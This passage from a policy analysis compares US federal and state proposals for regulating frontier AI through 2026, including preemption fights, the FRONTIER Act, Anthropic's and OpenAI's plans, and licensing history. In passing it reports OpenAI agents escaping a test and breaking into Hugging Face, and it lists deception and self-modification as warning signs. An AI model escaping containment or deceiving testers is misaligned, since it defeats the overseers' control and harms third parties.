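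So transparency laws were a substitute for the stricter state bills of 2024 and 2025, but they explain the failure of federal licensing much less convincingly. The Senate roadmap left licensing out in May 2024, 16 months before Newsom signed SB 53. If disclosure laws had removed the pressure for stronger rules, that pressure should have been weakest in California, which has had such a law the longest. But Wolffe reported that Becerra promised in November to move quickly on binding standards, outside checks, fuller reporting of incidents and a power to shut models down.

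## How did overriding state law become the main federal question?

State laws gave AI companies a reason to want a federal law. A federal bill could only restrict a developer that had no binding rules to follow, but it could help one already subject to rules in California, New York and Illinois by replacing three sets of rules with one. From 2025, Congress spent more effort on overriding state law, known as preemption, than on any other AI question. Lawmakers argued about who may regulate frontier models and said little about whether to license them.

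The fight over overriding state law began before any state had passed a frontier AI law. In early 2025, companies were worried about the number of state bills on the way. A leaked draft of a presidential order later put the number at more than 1,000, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulated AI. The ban's supporters chose the budget bill because the Senate can pass such bills with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Provisions passed this way must affect federal spending or revenue, so Senate Republicans led by Ted Cruz made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

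The moratorium had no federal safety rules attached. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes it as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing." On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the amendment, had first tried to negotiate a shorter ban with Cruz.

The margin overstates the opposition to preemption. The 99 included Cruz, who voted to strike his own provision once it was clearly going to lose. Blackburn later wrote her own preemption bill, a discussion draft that would create "one federal rulebook for AI," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The vote showed that the Senate would not override state laws without a federal replacement.

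### The defense bill and the December order

Republican leaders tried again that fall. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language in Congress in November. They hoped to attach it to the defense bill, which attracts proposals that could not pass alone because Congress passes the bill every year. Negotiators left the proposal out in early December.

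On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their federal broadband money. Trump also asked White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the proposed bill and did not limit which states the task force could sue.

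A president cannot override state law by signing an order. Federal statutes, treaties and valid regulations can, but Congress had passed no statute on frontier models. The task force would have to persuade a judge that a state law conflicted with some existing federal rule or with the Constitution, for example by burdening trade between the states too heavily. The Supreme Court made the trade argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms affected were in other states.

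No court ruling under the order had overturned the three state frontier laws by July 2026, when members of Congress introduced a bill aimed at all three. The administration had more success with a letter opposing a frontier AI bill in Utah, sponsored in 2026 by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The White House called the bill "unfixable," and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and will join the senate himself. One race is weak evidence of how voters see preemption, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not end his career in a Republican state.

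House Democrats answered Blackburn's draft with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would protect states' power to pass AI laws. Neither proposal appealed much to the other party.

### The Great American AI Act

The first serious bargain came from Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-led the House task force and supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Bullock reports that Trahan came to support a bill because of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities.

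The Great American AI Act came out on June 4, 2026, as a 269-page discussion draft. Its frontier rules would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and placed the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions were adequate. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would have licensed the verifiers. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, put CAISI's new budget at $100 million a year, up from $15 million.

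In return, for three years the draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said the three frontier laws would be "federalized," while other laws would be preempted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found no such distinction in the bill.

Some of the trades were bad for the states. California, for instance, requires large AI companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video, and the draft would have replaced part of that requirement with voluntary federal standards. Bullock thought "one-to-one" preemption, in which a federal audit rule replaces only state audit rules, would be a very reasonable compromise. But he doubted a court would read "specifically regulating" so narrowly, since no existing preemption law uses the phrase. He called the draft the best federal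 framework yet proposed, but said it should not pass as written.

Bullock also found a gap in the verification system. The government could penalize a developer for failing to hire a verifier or open its records, but a developer that hired a verifier and opened its records might not have to act on what the verifier found.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal transparency and audit sections would have expired after three years, along with the preemption. Companies would then have faced state regulation again and the public would have lost the federal rules, so both sides would have had a reason to negotiate a renewal.

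### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, which was referred to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report on it by its release and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also register, follow a published safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Only a very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, needs a licensed verifier.

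The act closes one gap in California's law by applying its penalties to every frontier developer, not only large ones. But the Commerce Department may raise the thresholds and not lower them. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, officials would have to ask Congress to extend the act to that model.

| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July bill |
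|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licensed verifier | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Regulator | CAISI, with $100 million a year | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; no sum named |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the safety rules | $1 million a day | $1 million a day for each violation |
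| Who can sue | Federal and state attorneys general | Federal and state attorneys general |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws overridden | Those "specifically regulating" model development | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | No end date |

The verifier assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $300 billion in benefits would pass despite a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $100 billion, but a licensing agency might well refuse it.

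At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the government. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. A developer that ignores these deadlines can be fined, but the bill does not clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. It tells the department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action," but that phrase appears in a list of rules for verifiers, so it may not apply to developers.

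If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, and can also do so without an alert. A developer served with a provisional order has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the government must justify the order. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses 45 days after it is served unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings. Violating either kind of order can cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation can mean up to ten years in prison.

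No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June lasted 18 days, so a similar order under the act could begin and end without a judge examining the evidence. But Anthropic would have received written reasons, a hearing on request and a list of conditions for lifting the order. The act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still try to use export controls by citing a lesser danger.

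On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

### A floor or a ceiling?

A federal floor sets a minimum standard that states can exceed, while a ceiling bars them from being stricter. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the June draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling.

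The July bill would also limit how far states can go, but in a smaller area. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, this is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. A state might argue that duties already in force are not "new." California's training-data disclosure rule would probably survive, since it is not about catastrophic risk, and so would state laws protecting children and whistleblowers. The bill also does not clearly prevent a state from banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban is neither a disclosure rule nor an audit requirement.

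Supporters of a single standard say that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines," as Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored both versions, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office. So far, only three state laws cover frontier models, and they are similar. For example, a company that meets New York's deadline for reporting an incident will usually meet California's too. The complaint is stronger for AI law as a whole, because states regulate uses ranging from hiring software to chatbots, but the July bill would not override most of those laws.

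Bullock makes a better argument for federal rules, that states cannot administer their own well. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards for them. Since developers choose and pay their auditors, he expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. California cannot force a company to write a useful safety framework, and he cites xAI's brief, general document as an example. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for audits and frameworks, but only if its leaders wanted to. Bullock notes that Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

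Supporters of state regulation point to Congress's record. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" because state legislators had been a backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Preemption has opponents on the right too, including Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who called it a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill also has no end date, which would make any mistake in it harder to correct.

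The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on outside audits of AI companies, praised the July bill but raised a practical objection about timing. It wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill has no such delay. If it became law on January 1, 2027, states would lose their powers that day, but officials would have until June 30 to set up incident reporting, and large developers would not need a safety framework or an audit until January 2028. Verifiers would start even later, up to a year after the department licensed the first one able to do the work.

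### Rival to licensing, or the price of stronger rules?

The licensing effort in Congress had already stalled in 2024, so preemption did not displace it, but preemption may have kept the idea from coming back in 2025. That year's most prominent congressional vote on AI was about whether states could regulate it, and groups that wanted stricter federal rules had to devote money and attention to defending state rules. In June 2026, ARI was still running advertisements in Massachusetts to turn Trahan against preemption.

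By then, supporters of preemption were also offering safety rules in exchange for it. In 2025 they had offered none and lost 99–1. In June 2026 they offered transparency rules and audits, and in July they accepted narrower preemption along with an emergency power to stop models. Bullock, who had opposed the June draft, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." His quote appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Lori Trahan's office that left out the bill's opponents. ARI was less enthusiastic and titled its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

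The state laws made this trade possible. Without laws to preempt, Obernolte would have had little reason to offer Democrats anything. Other events also contributed. Trahan had already changed her mind because of Mythos, and the July bill came out the same week as news that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, cited the escape as a reason to act.

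The July bill would license only verifiers, and it would also stop states from licensing models to reduce catastrophic risk. The state audit rules it overrides include any requirement with that aim that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" as a condition of training or releasing a model. California's November proposals might lead it to require approval from its certified verifiers before a model is released, which the bill would prevent.

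## Do the proposals of 2026 amount to licensing?

The FRONTIER Act would license only the verifiers who check AI models, but other federal proposals of 2026 would give officials more direct control over the models. One of them, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would create a full licensing requirement. Most of the others would let a developer release a model unless someone stopped the release, though sometimes only after a mandatory test or a waiting period.

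### Anthropic's June framework

Amodei's June essay took the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for AI regulation, but Anthropic's detailed proposal did not go that far. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) set a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. To be covered, a developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules would address biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

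A covered developer would test its own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. When it released a significantly more capable model, it would also publish a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and dangers. An independent evaluator would regularly review the latest risk report, with access to the unredacted version and to the developer's best models. No one would have to approve a release, so a developer could publish the system card and release the model on the same day. The evaluator might not review that model until months later.

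The framework lists four violations that would allow officials to act:

1. The developer has not completed and published a required report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards in place.

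Officials could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. The ban comes closest to a license, because the developer could not lawfully release a new model until it had corrected the violation. But it would apply only to a developer that had already committed a violation.

Anthropic also offered several ways to limit this power, including barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. If a lenient evaluator approved a model and the agency's scientists disagreed, officials could challenge the evaluator's independence or access but could not block the model based on the scientists' assessment. Anthropic recognized that companies might seek out lenient evaluators, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

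Another option would require the agency to sue instead of issuing orders itself. The model would then normally stay available during the case, whereas under a direct order it would be unavailable while the company appealed. For imminent dangers, Anthropic suggested fast-tracked lawsuits or temporary orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

### The bill leaked in October

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Officials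 would need a judge in Washington, D.C., to block the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework." That is partly true, since the framework had offered lawsuits as one way to restrain the agency. But the framework would have let officials act on a "significant" risk, while the bill required an "imminent" one. Suppose an evaluator finds a 5% chance each year that a model will help someone start an outbreak that kills 10,000 people. Most people would call that risk significant, but a judge might decide it was not imminent, because officials knew of no one planning an attack.

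Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine laboratories periodically. A laboratory could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment, so a slow assessment would delay the warning but not the release.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The Commerce Department's June order gives that argument some support, because officials took two Anthropic models offline with a letter, without needing a judge. However, the order's legal basis was doubtful, and the comparison works only if the bill would keep officials from using export controls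 this way.

The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, an issue already dividing Democrats, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). In June, Anthropic had opposed any preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry." Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A clearer preemption clause would not change the test for blocking a model.

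### Amodei's November plan

Amodei asked for stricter controls in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training, place evaluators inside laboratories, and require outside testing. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

These rules would cover work the public never sees, which addresses the 2023 complaint that a check at release comes too late. They would still not amount to a license for training if the wait ended automatically and training was lawful until officials objected. Amodei left legislators to settle the compute threshold, the standard of proof and the route to court.

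### What happens if the reviewer is late?

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law resembles licensing in that it would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's ability to evaluate every new model on time.

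Suppose five laboratories each finish a new model every four months, or 15 models a year, and the agency can complete ten evaluations a year. These figures are invented, though Khan puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. Under OpenAI's rule, five models a year would come out without a finished evaluation. Under a license with no deadline, every model would eventually be tested, but the backlog would grow by five models a year. A developer applying after one year would wait six months for its evaluation to begin, and one applying after two years would wait a year.

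The default also affects who wants the agency to be well staffed. Under OpenAI's rule, a company that wants to avoid a thorough test benefits when Congress cuts the agency's budget. Under a license, the same cut could keep the company's product off the market, so it has a reason to lobby for more examiners.

A law can combine the two approaches, for example by setting a deadline but letting officials extend it once for a model with alarming early results. It also has to specify when the countdown starts, since a developer might otherwise use up the time by handing over files late. Romney's 2024 bill dealt with this by starting its 90 days only when officials had accepted the developer's notice.

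Anthropic's June framework has a different default. If the required evaluation is missing, the developer has committed a violation, and officials can seek to stop its next model. This gives the developer a reason to make sure the evaluator finishes, but it does little about the model already on the market. The framework also sets no deadline for the agency to act.

### Warner's bills

Senator Mark Warner's July bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would require developers to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. President Trump's June order allows the government up to 30 days of early access to a model, but only if the developer agrees.

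The bill covers a model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, according to the text from Senator Warner's office (2026). It has no compute threshold, so it could cover a small but dangerous model that such a threshold would miss. It could also leave developers unsure whether their models are covered, especially open-weight models, which strangers will modify in unpredictable ways.

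With the weights, the NSA could run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's. But PolicyRisk's summary describes a duty to provide access and no duty to obtain approval. A developer that handed over everything on time could release the model on the 22nd day, even if the agency had not finished testing. That makes the July bill a registration and testing law with a waiting period.

Warner also proposed an AI Safety Board, which would have access to models 45 days before release. This would give testers more than twice as much time, but access alone would not make it a license either. Unless the board could forbid a release, the developer could go ahead after 45 days regardless of the results. If the bill gave the board that power, officials could block a model before its weights were public.

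### The Senate negotiators' draft

The bill that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Stan, citing Reuters, reports that a company could challenge such a decision in federal court. The government would therefore act first and the company would have to sue, whereas Anthropic's October draft would require the government to go to court before stopping anything.

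The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. The rules would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, which Reuters took to mean those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The reported terms include no compute threshold, standard of proof or deadline for a decision. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said the Commerce Committee might hold a markup, a meeting to amend and vote on a bill. He had canceled an earlier one before the August recess to focus on child safety.

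These terms describe a blocking power, but the final text could bring it closer to a license. If the law required developers to give notice and wait until officials had finished testing, developers could not release a model without the government's agreement, whatever the sponsors called the requirement.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the act would immediately pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

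The department would also review individual projects. Companies would submit plans before development and need final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would therefore license both the company and the model, a choice that *Frontier AI Regulation* had left open in 2023. The developer would have to satisfy the department's rules and could not release the model until the department approved it, even if the decision was late.

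The Sanders–Casar bill's threshold would cover more companies than Anthropic's, although both start at 10^25 FLOP. A startup that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, earned $20 million a year and spent $100 million on research would need a charter under the bill but would be exempt under Anthropic's framework. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that the secretary could adjust the definition of advanced AI as the technology changed and would have complete access to a laboratory's computers and buildings.

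The bill would ban superintelligence itself rather than license it, since no company could apply for permission to build it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence broadly, including systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. AI models already match skilled people at many tasks, so on a strict reading the permanent ban could cover some existing models that the sponsors presumably meant to license.

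It is also unclear how the bill would treat warning signs. Roll Call reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. The sponsors' summary instead describes an agency that would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. If a model deceived a tester once, its developer could repair it under the summary's approach but might have to abandon it under a ban.

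Under the bill, House bill 10538, people who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach."

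### The proposals compared

A dash means that the terms described above do not settle the point.

| Proposal | Threshold | Is release forbidden until permitted? | What must someone prove? | If the reviewer is late | Route to court | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | No | Officials show one of four violations | Release goes ahead, but a missing evaluation is a violation | Agency sues, or developer appeals | Company proposal |
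| OpenAI's blueprint, June | – | No, but testing is compulsory | Nothing, since CAISI cannot block a release | Release goes ahead after the deadline | – | Company proposal |
| Warner's bills | July bill: ability to do tasks that pose a serious risk | July bill: no, but developers must give access 21 days ahead; later plan: access 45 days ahead | – | July bill: release goes ahead after 21 days | – | July bill introduced; Cruz objected to the Safety Board bill |
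| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, September | Most advanced capabilities | No | Officials judge the model unsafe | – | Company challenges the decision in federal court | Under negotiation, with no text published by mid-September |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September | 10^25 operations, adjustable | Yes | Developer satisfies the department's rules | No release | – | Introduced in the House as bill 10538 |
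| Anthropic's leaked bill, October | – | No | Government shows an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Release goes ahead | Government needs an order from a federal judge | Draft shown to lawmakers |
| Amodei's plan, November | – | No | – | – | – | Outline of legislation |

The Sanders–Casar bill is the only proposal in the table that would create a license. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which is not in the table, would also create one by requiring approval before the release of an advanced model. Anthropic's framework, its leaked bill and the Senate negotiators' draft contain blocking powers of very different strengths, and Amodei's November plan would extend such a power to training. Warner's July bill and OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to submit to tests but would not let the testers refuse permission.

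The proposals also differ on who sets the safety standard. The Sanders–Casar department would write its own rules. Anthropic's leaked bill would put the standard for blocking a model in the statute, while Anthropic's framework would rely heavily on evaluators' judgment. The duty of care proposed by the Senate negotiators could leave much of the standard to courts.

### Is this the "prior approval" that Cruz opposed?

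Cruz objected to Warner's AI Safety Board bill on the Senate floor. An objection can block unanimous consent, but a committee can still take up the bill. Cruz also had influence over that route because he chairs the Commerce Committee, which had received the earlier testing bills.

Cruz had attacked "prior approval" at the May 2025 hearing. A compulsory 45-day wait has one of the same drawbacks, because a company would have to hold back a finished product even if the tests found nothing wrong. But some of the wait could overlap with the company's internal use of the model, and the company would know when the wait would end, whereas an approval process continues until officials are satisfied.

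Cruz also does not reject all federal control, because the draft he was negotiating would let the government stop a release. Officials would need to learn that a model was dangerous before they could use that power, and early access would give them a way to find out. Without it, they might have to rely on the developer's own report or wait for an accident.

### Would the rules protect Anthropic from competition?

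David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in December. In June, Axios had predicted the related complaint that Anthropic was using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy. The charge of regulatory capture has some basis, since a rule that slows every laboratory tends to keep the leaders ahead, and Anthropic is one of them.

However, the wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one would most affect the companies with the strongest models. Anthropic's June thresholds would also exempt startups until they were earning or spending enormous sums, and a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator. Khan makes a better argument about OpenAI's blueprint, which promises to protect startups but leaves its threshold undefined. He compares the blueprint's audits and tests to a "tollbooth" that a startup would reach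 just as it tried to enter the frontier market.

Hashim accused Anthropic of nearly the opposite, arguing that the leaked bill put the company's business interests ahead of safety by making the rules too weak, and that it could forestall stronger ones later. A company can benefit from weak rules as well as from rules that burden its rivals, so Anthropic's support for a law is not enough to show whether the law is good. The blocking test and the choice of evaluators are better evidence. Both were more favorable to Anthropic in the leaked bill than in the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Department suspend a model before a hearing.

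### Who should set the standards?

In a September 2026 letter, a coalition of AI safety advocates demanded that the government set the standards. This addresses a weakness in several company plans. Under OpenAI's blueprint, for example, CAISI would develop its tests with the firms it was testing. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical skill, in this case the companies. The White House accord signed the same month as the letter also left the standards mostly to the companies.

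The main difficulty is the lack of agreed methods for measuring some of these risks. Khan's examples are loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and he says that even tests for hacking and weapons of mass destruction are unsettled. Government rules can also take a long time to write. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later officials still hadn't settled the definition of the incidents that companies must report.

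This is a reason to fund the work early, but it doesn't show that companies would do it better, since they face the same scientific problems and have a stake in the answers. Khan thinks that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could evaluate them itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. Anthropic accepts in its framework that a government agency would ideally be able to do this, and recommends private evaluators partly because the agency is not ready.

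Government standards would not by themselves create a licensing requirement. A law could punish companies that broke the standards without requiring anyone to get permission first, as in Tom Wheeler's plan. The coalition's demand specifies who would set the standards, but not whether developers would need approval.

### Why do sponsors avoid the word "license"?

Most of the sponsors avoid the word "licensing" because they are not proposing a license. A power to block is easier to reconcile with the First Amendment than a requirement to seek permission, and it can attract legislators such as Cruz who have spoken against prior approval.

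The word "licensing" is also politically risky, because critics charged that Altman's plan was regulatory capture and President Trump disclaimed licensing in his June order. A sponsor who needs Republican votes or the president's signature has good reason to choose another term. The companies and legislators still speak of licensing evaluators, as in Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act, and the word seems to cause less alarm in that use.

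Sanders and Casar call the permission their bill requires a "charter," the term for what a new bank needs before it can open. They were not looking for a mild term, since they put "ban" in the bill's title. Calling it a charter may not spare them the old argument about licensing. Within seven weeks of the bill's introduction, Wilkins was describing the bill as a "permitting process."

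## What would have to happen for licensing to become law?

Any member of Congress can introduce a licensing bill, as Sanders and Casar did. To pass one, supporters would probably need several of six things: a serious incident, public demand, a favorable Congress, a president who will sign, support from AI companies, and an agency that can test models. Some of these are closer to happening than they were in late 2023, but the president is less likely to sign.

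| Condition | Late 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | None that drew comparable attention | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, with no reported injuries |
| Public demand | 70% supported approval in advance in an April survey | 91% want "safety guardrails" |
| Congress | Democratic Senate, Republican House | Republican until January, then Democratic in both chambers |
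| President | Biden, who had just ordered developers to report on their largest models | Trump, who says existing powers are adequate |
| Company support | OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for licenses | Anthropic wants a blocking power; OpenAI wants proof of safeguards but names no enforcer |
| Testing body | AI Safety Institute, announced that November | CAISI, with about $15 million a year and no permanent leader |

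### Do disasters produce licensing?

People who expect a disaster to lead to AI licensing often point to the history of drug regulation. In the fall of 1937, more than 100 Americans, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June.

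That bill was already well advanced when people began to die. Senator Royal Copeland, a New York Democrat, had introduced the first version in 1933, and the Senate had passed a later one in March 1937. The bill dealt mainly with false labels, adulterated products and dangerous cosmetics. In response to the disaster, Congress added a requirement that companies send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

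Even then, Congress did not create a full license. Under the 1938 law, a company could normally start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Several of the AI proposals of 2026 are similar, combining a waiting period with a power to block.

In October 1962, Congress changed the default so that no new drug could be sold without the FDA's explicit approval and proof that the drug works. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, had been investigating drug prices since 1959. A Senate committee had just weakened his bill when Americans learned in July 1962 that one FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking its distributor for more data. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Kefauver had wanted the effectiveness requirement before the scandal, and that requirement had little to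 do with thalidomide, which was dangerous but an effective sedative.

Drug licensing therefore took two disasters about 25 years apart, and both times Congress already had a bill it could strengthen. Other disasters have produced much weaker rules. In May 2021 criminals hacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel, and it shut the pipeline down for days. Ten months later Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but did not require them to get permission to operate.

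### Why did the incidents of 2026 not produce a law?

The Hugging Face attack in July looked more like the pipeline hack than the poisonings of 1937, because it was alarming but few members of Congress had constituents hurt by it. Political alarm grew in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Days later, heads of the largest laboratories called for a slower pace and AI stocks fell around the world, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story.

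Senators responded quickly. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The group around Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed giving the commerce secretary the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and to send government auditors to test their products. Thune said Congress could put "guardrails" around the most serious threats without hurting the country's position in the AI race.

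No federal statute had followed by early December, but that was too soon to conclude that the incidents had no effect. The 1938 drug law took about eight months after the deaths, even though the Senate had already passed a bill. It had been less than five months since the Hugging Face attack, and members of Congress had spent much of that time campaigning. On December 4, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) still cited rogue cyberattacks in describing Democrats' push for action. California, where one party controls the government, moved much faster.

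A worse incident would probably most help whichever bill was furthest along. In late 2026 the leading candidates, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate negotiators' draft, would let officials block a model but would not require a license. How the model had been tested would matter too. If it had passed every required test and then helped cause an outbreak, Congress might want better tests. The case for requiring approval would be much easier to make if the company had released the model without any outside test.

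### Does the public want licensing?

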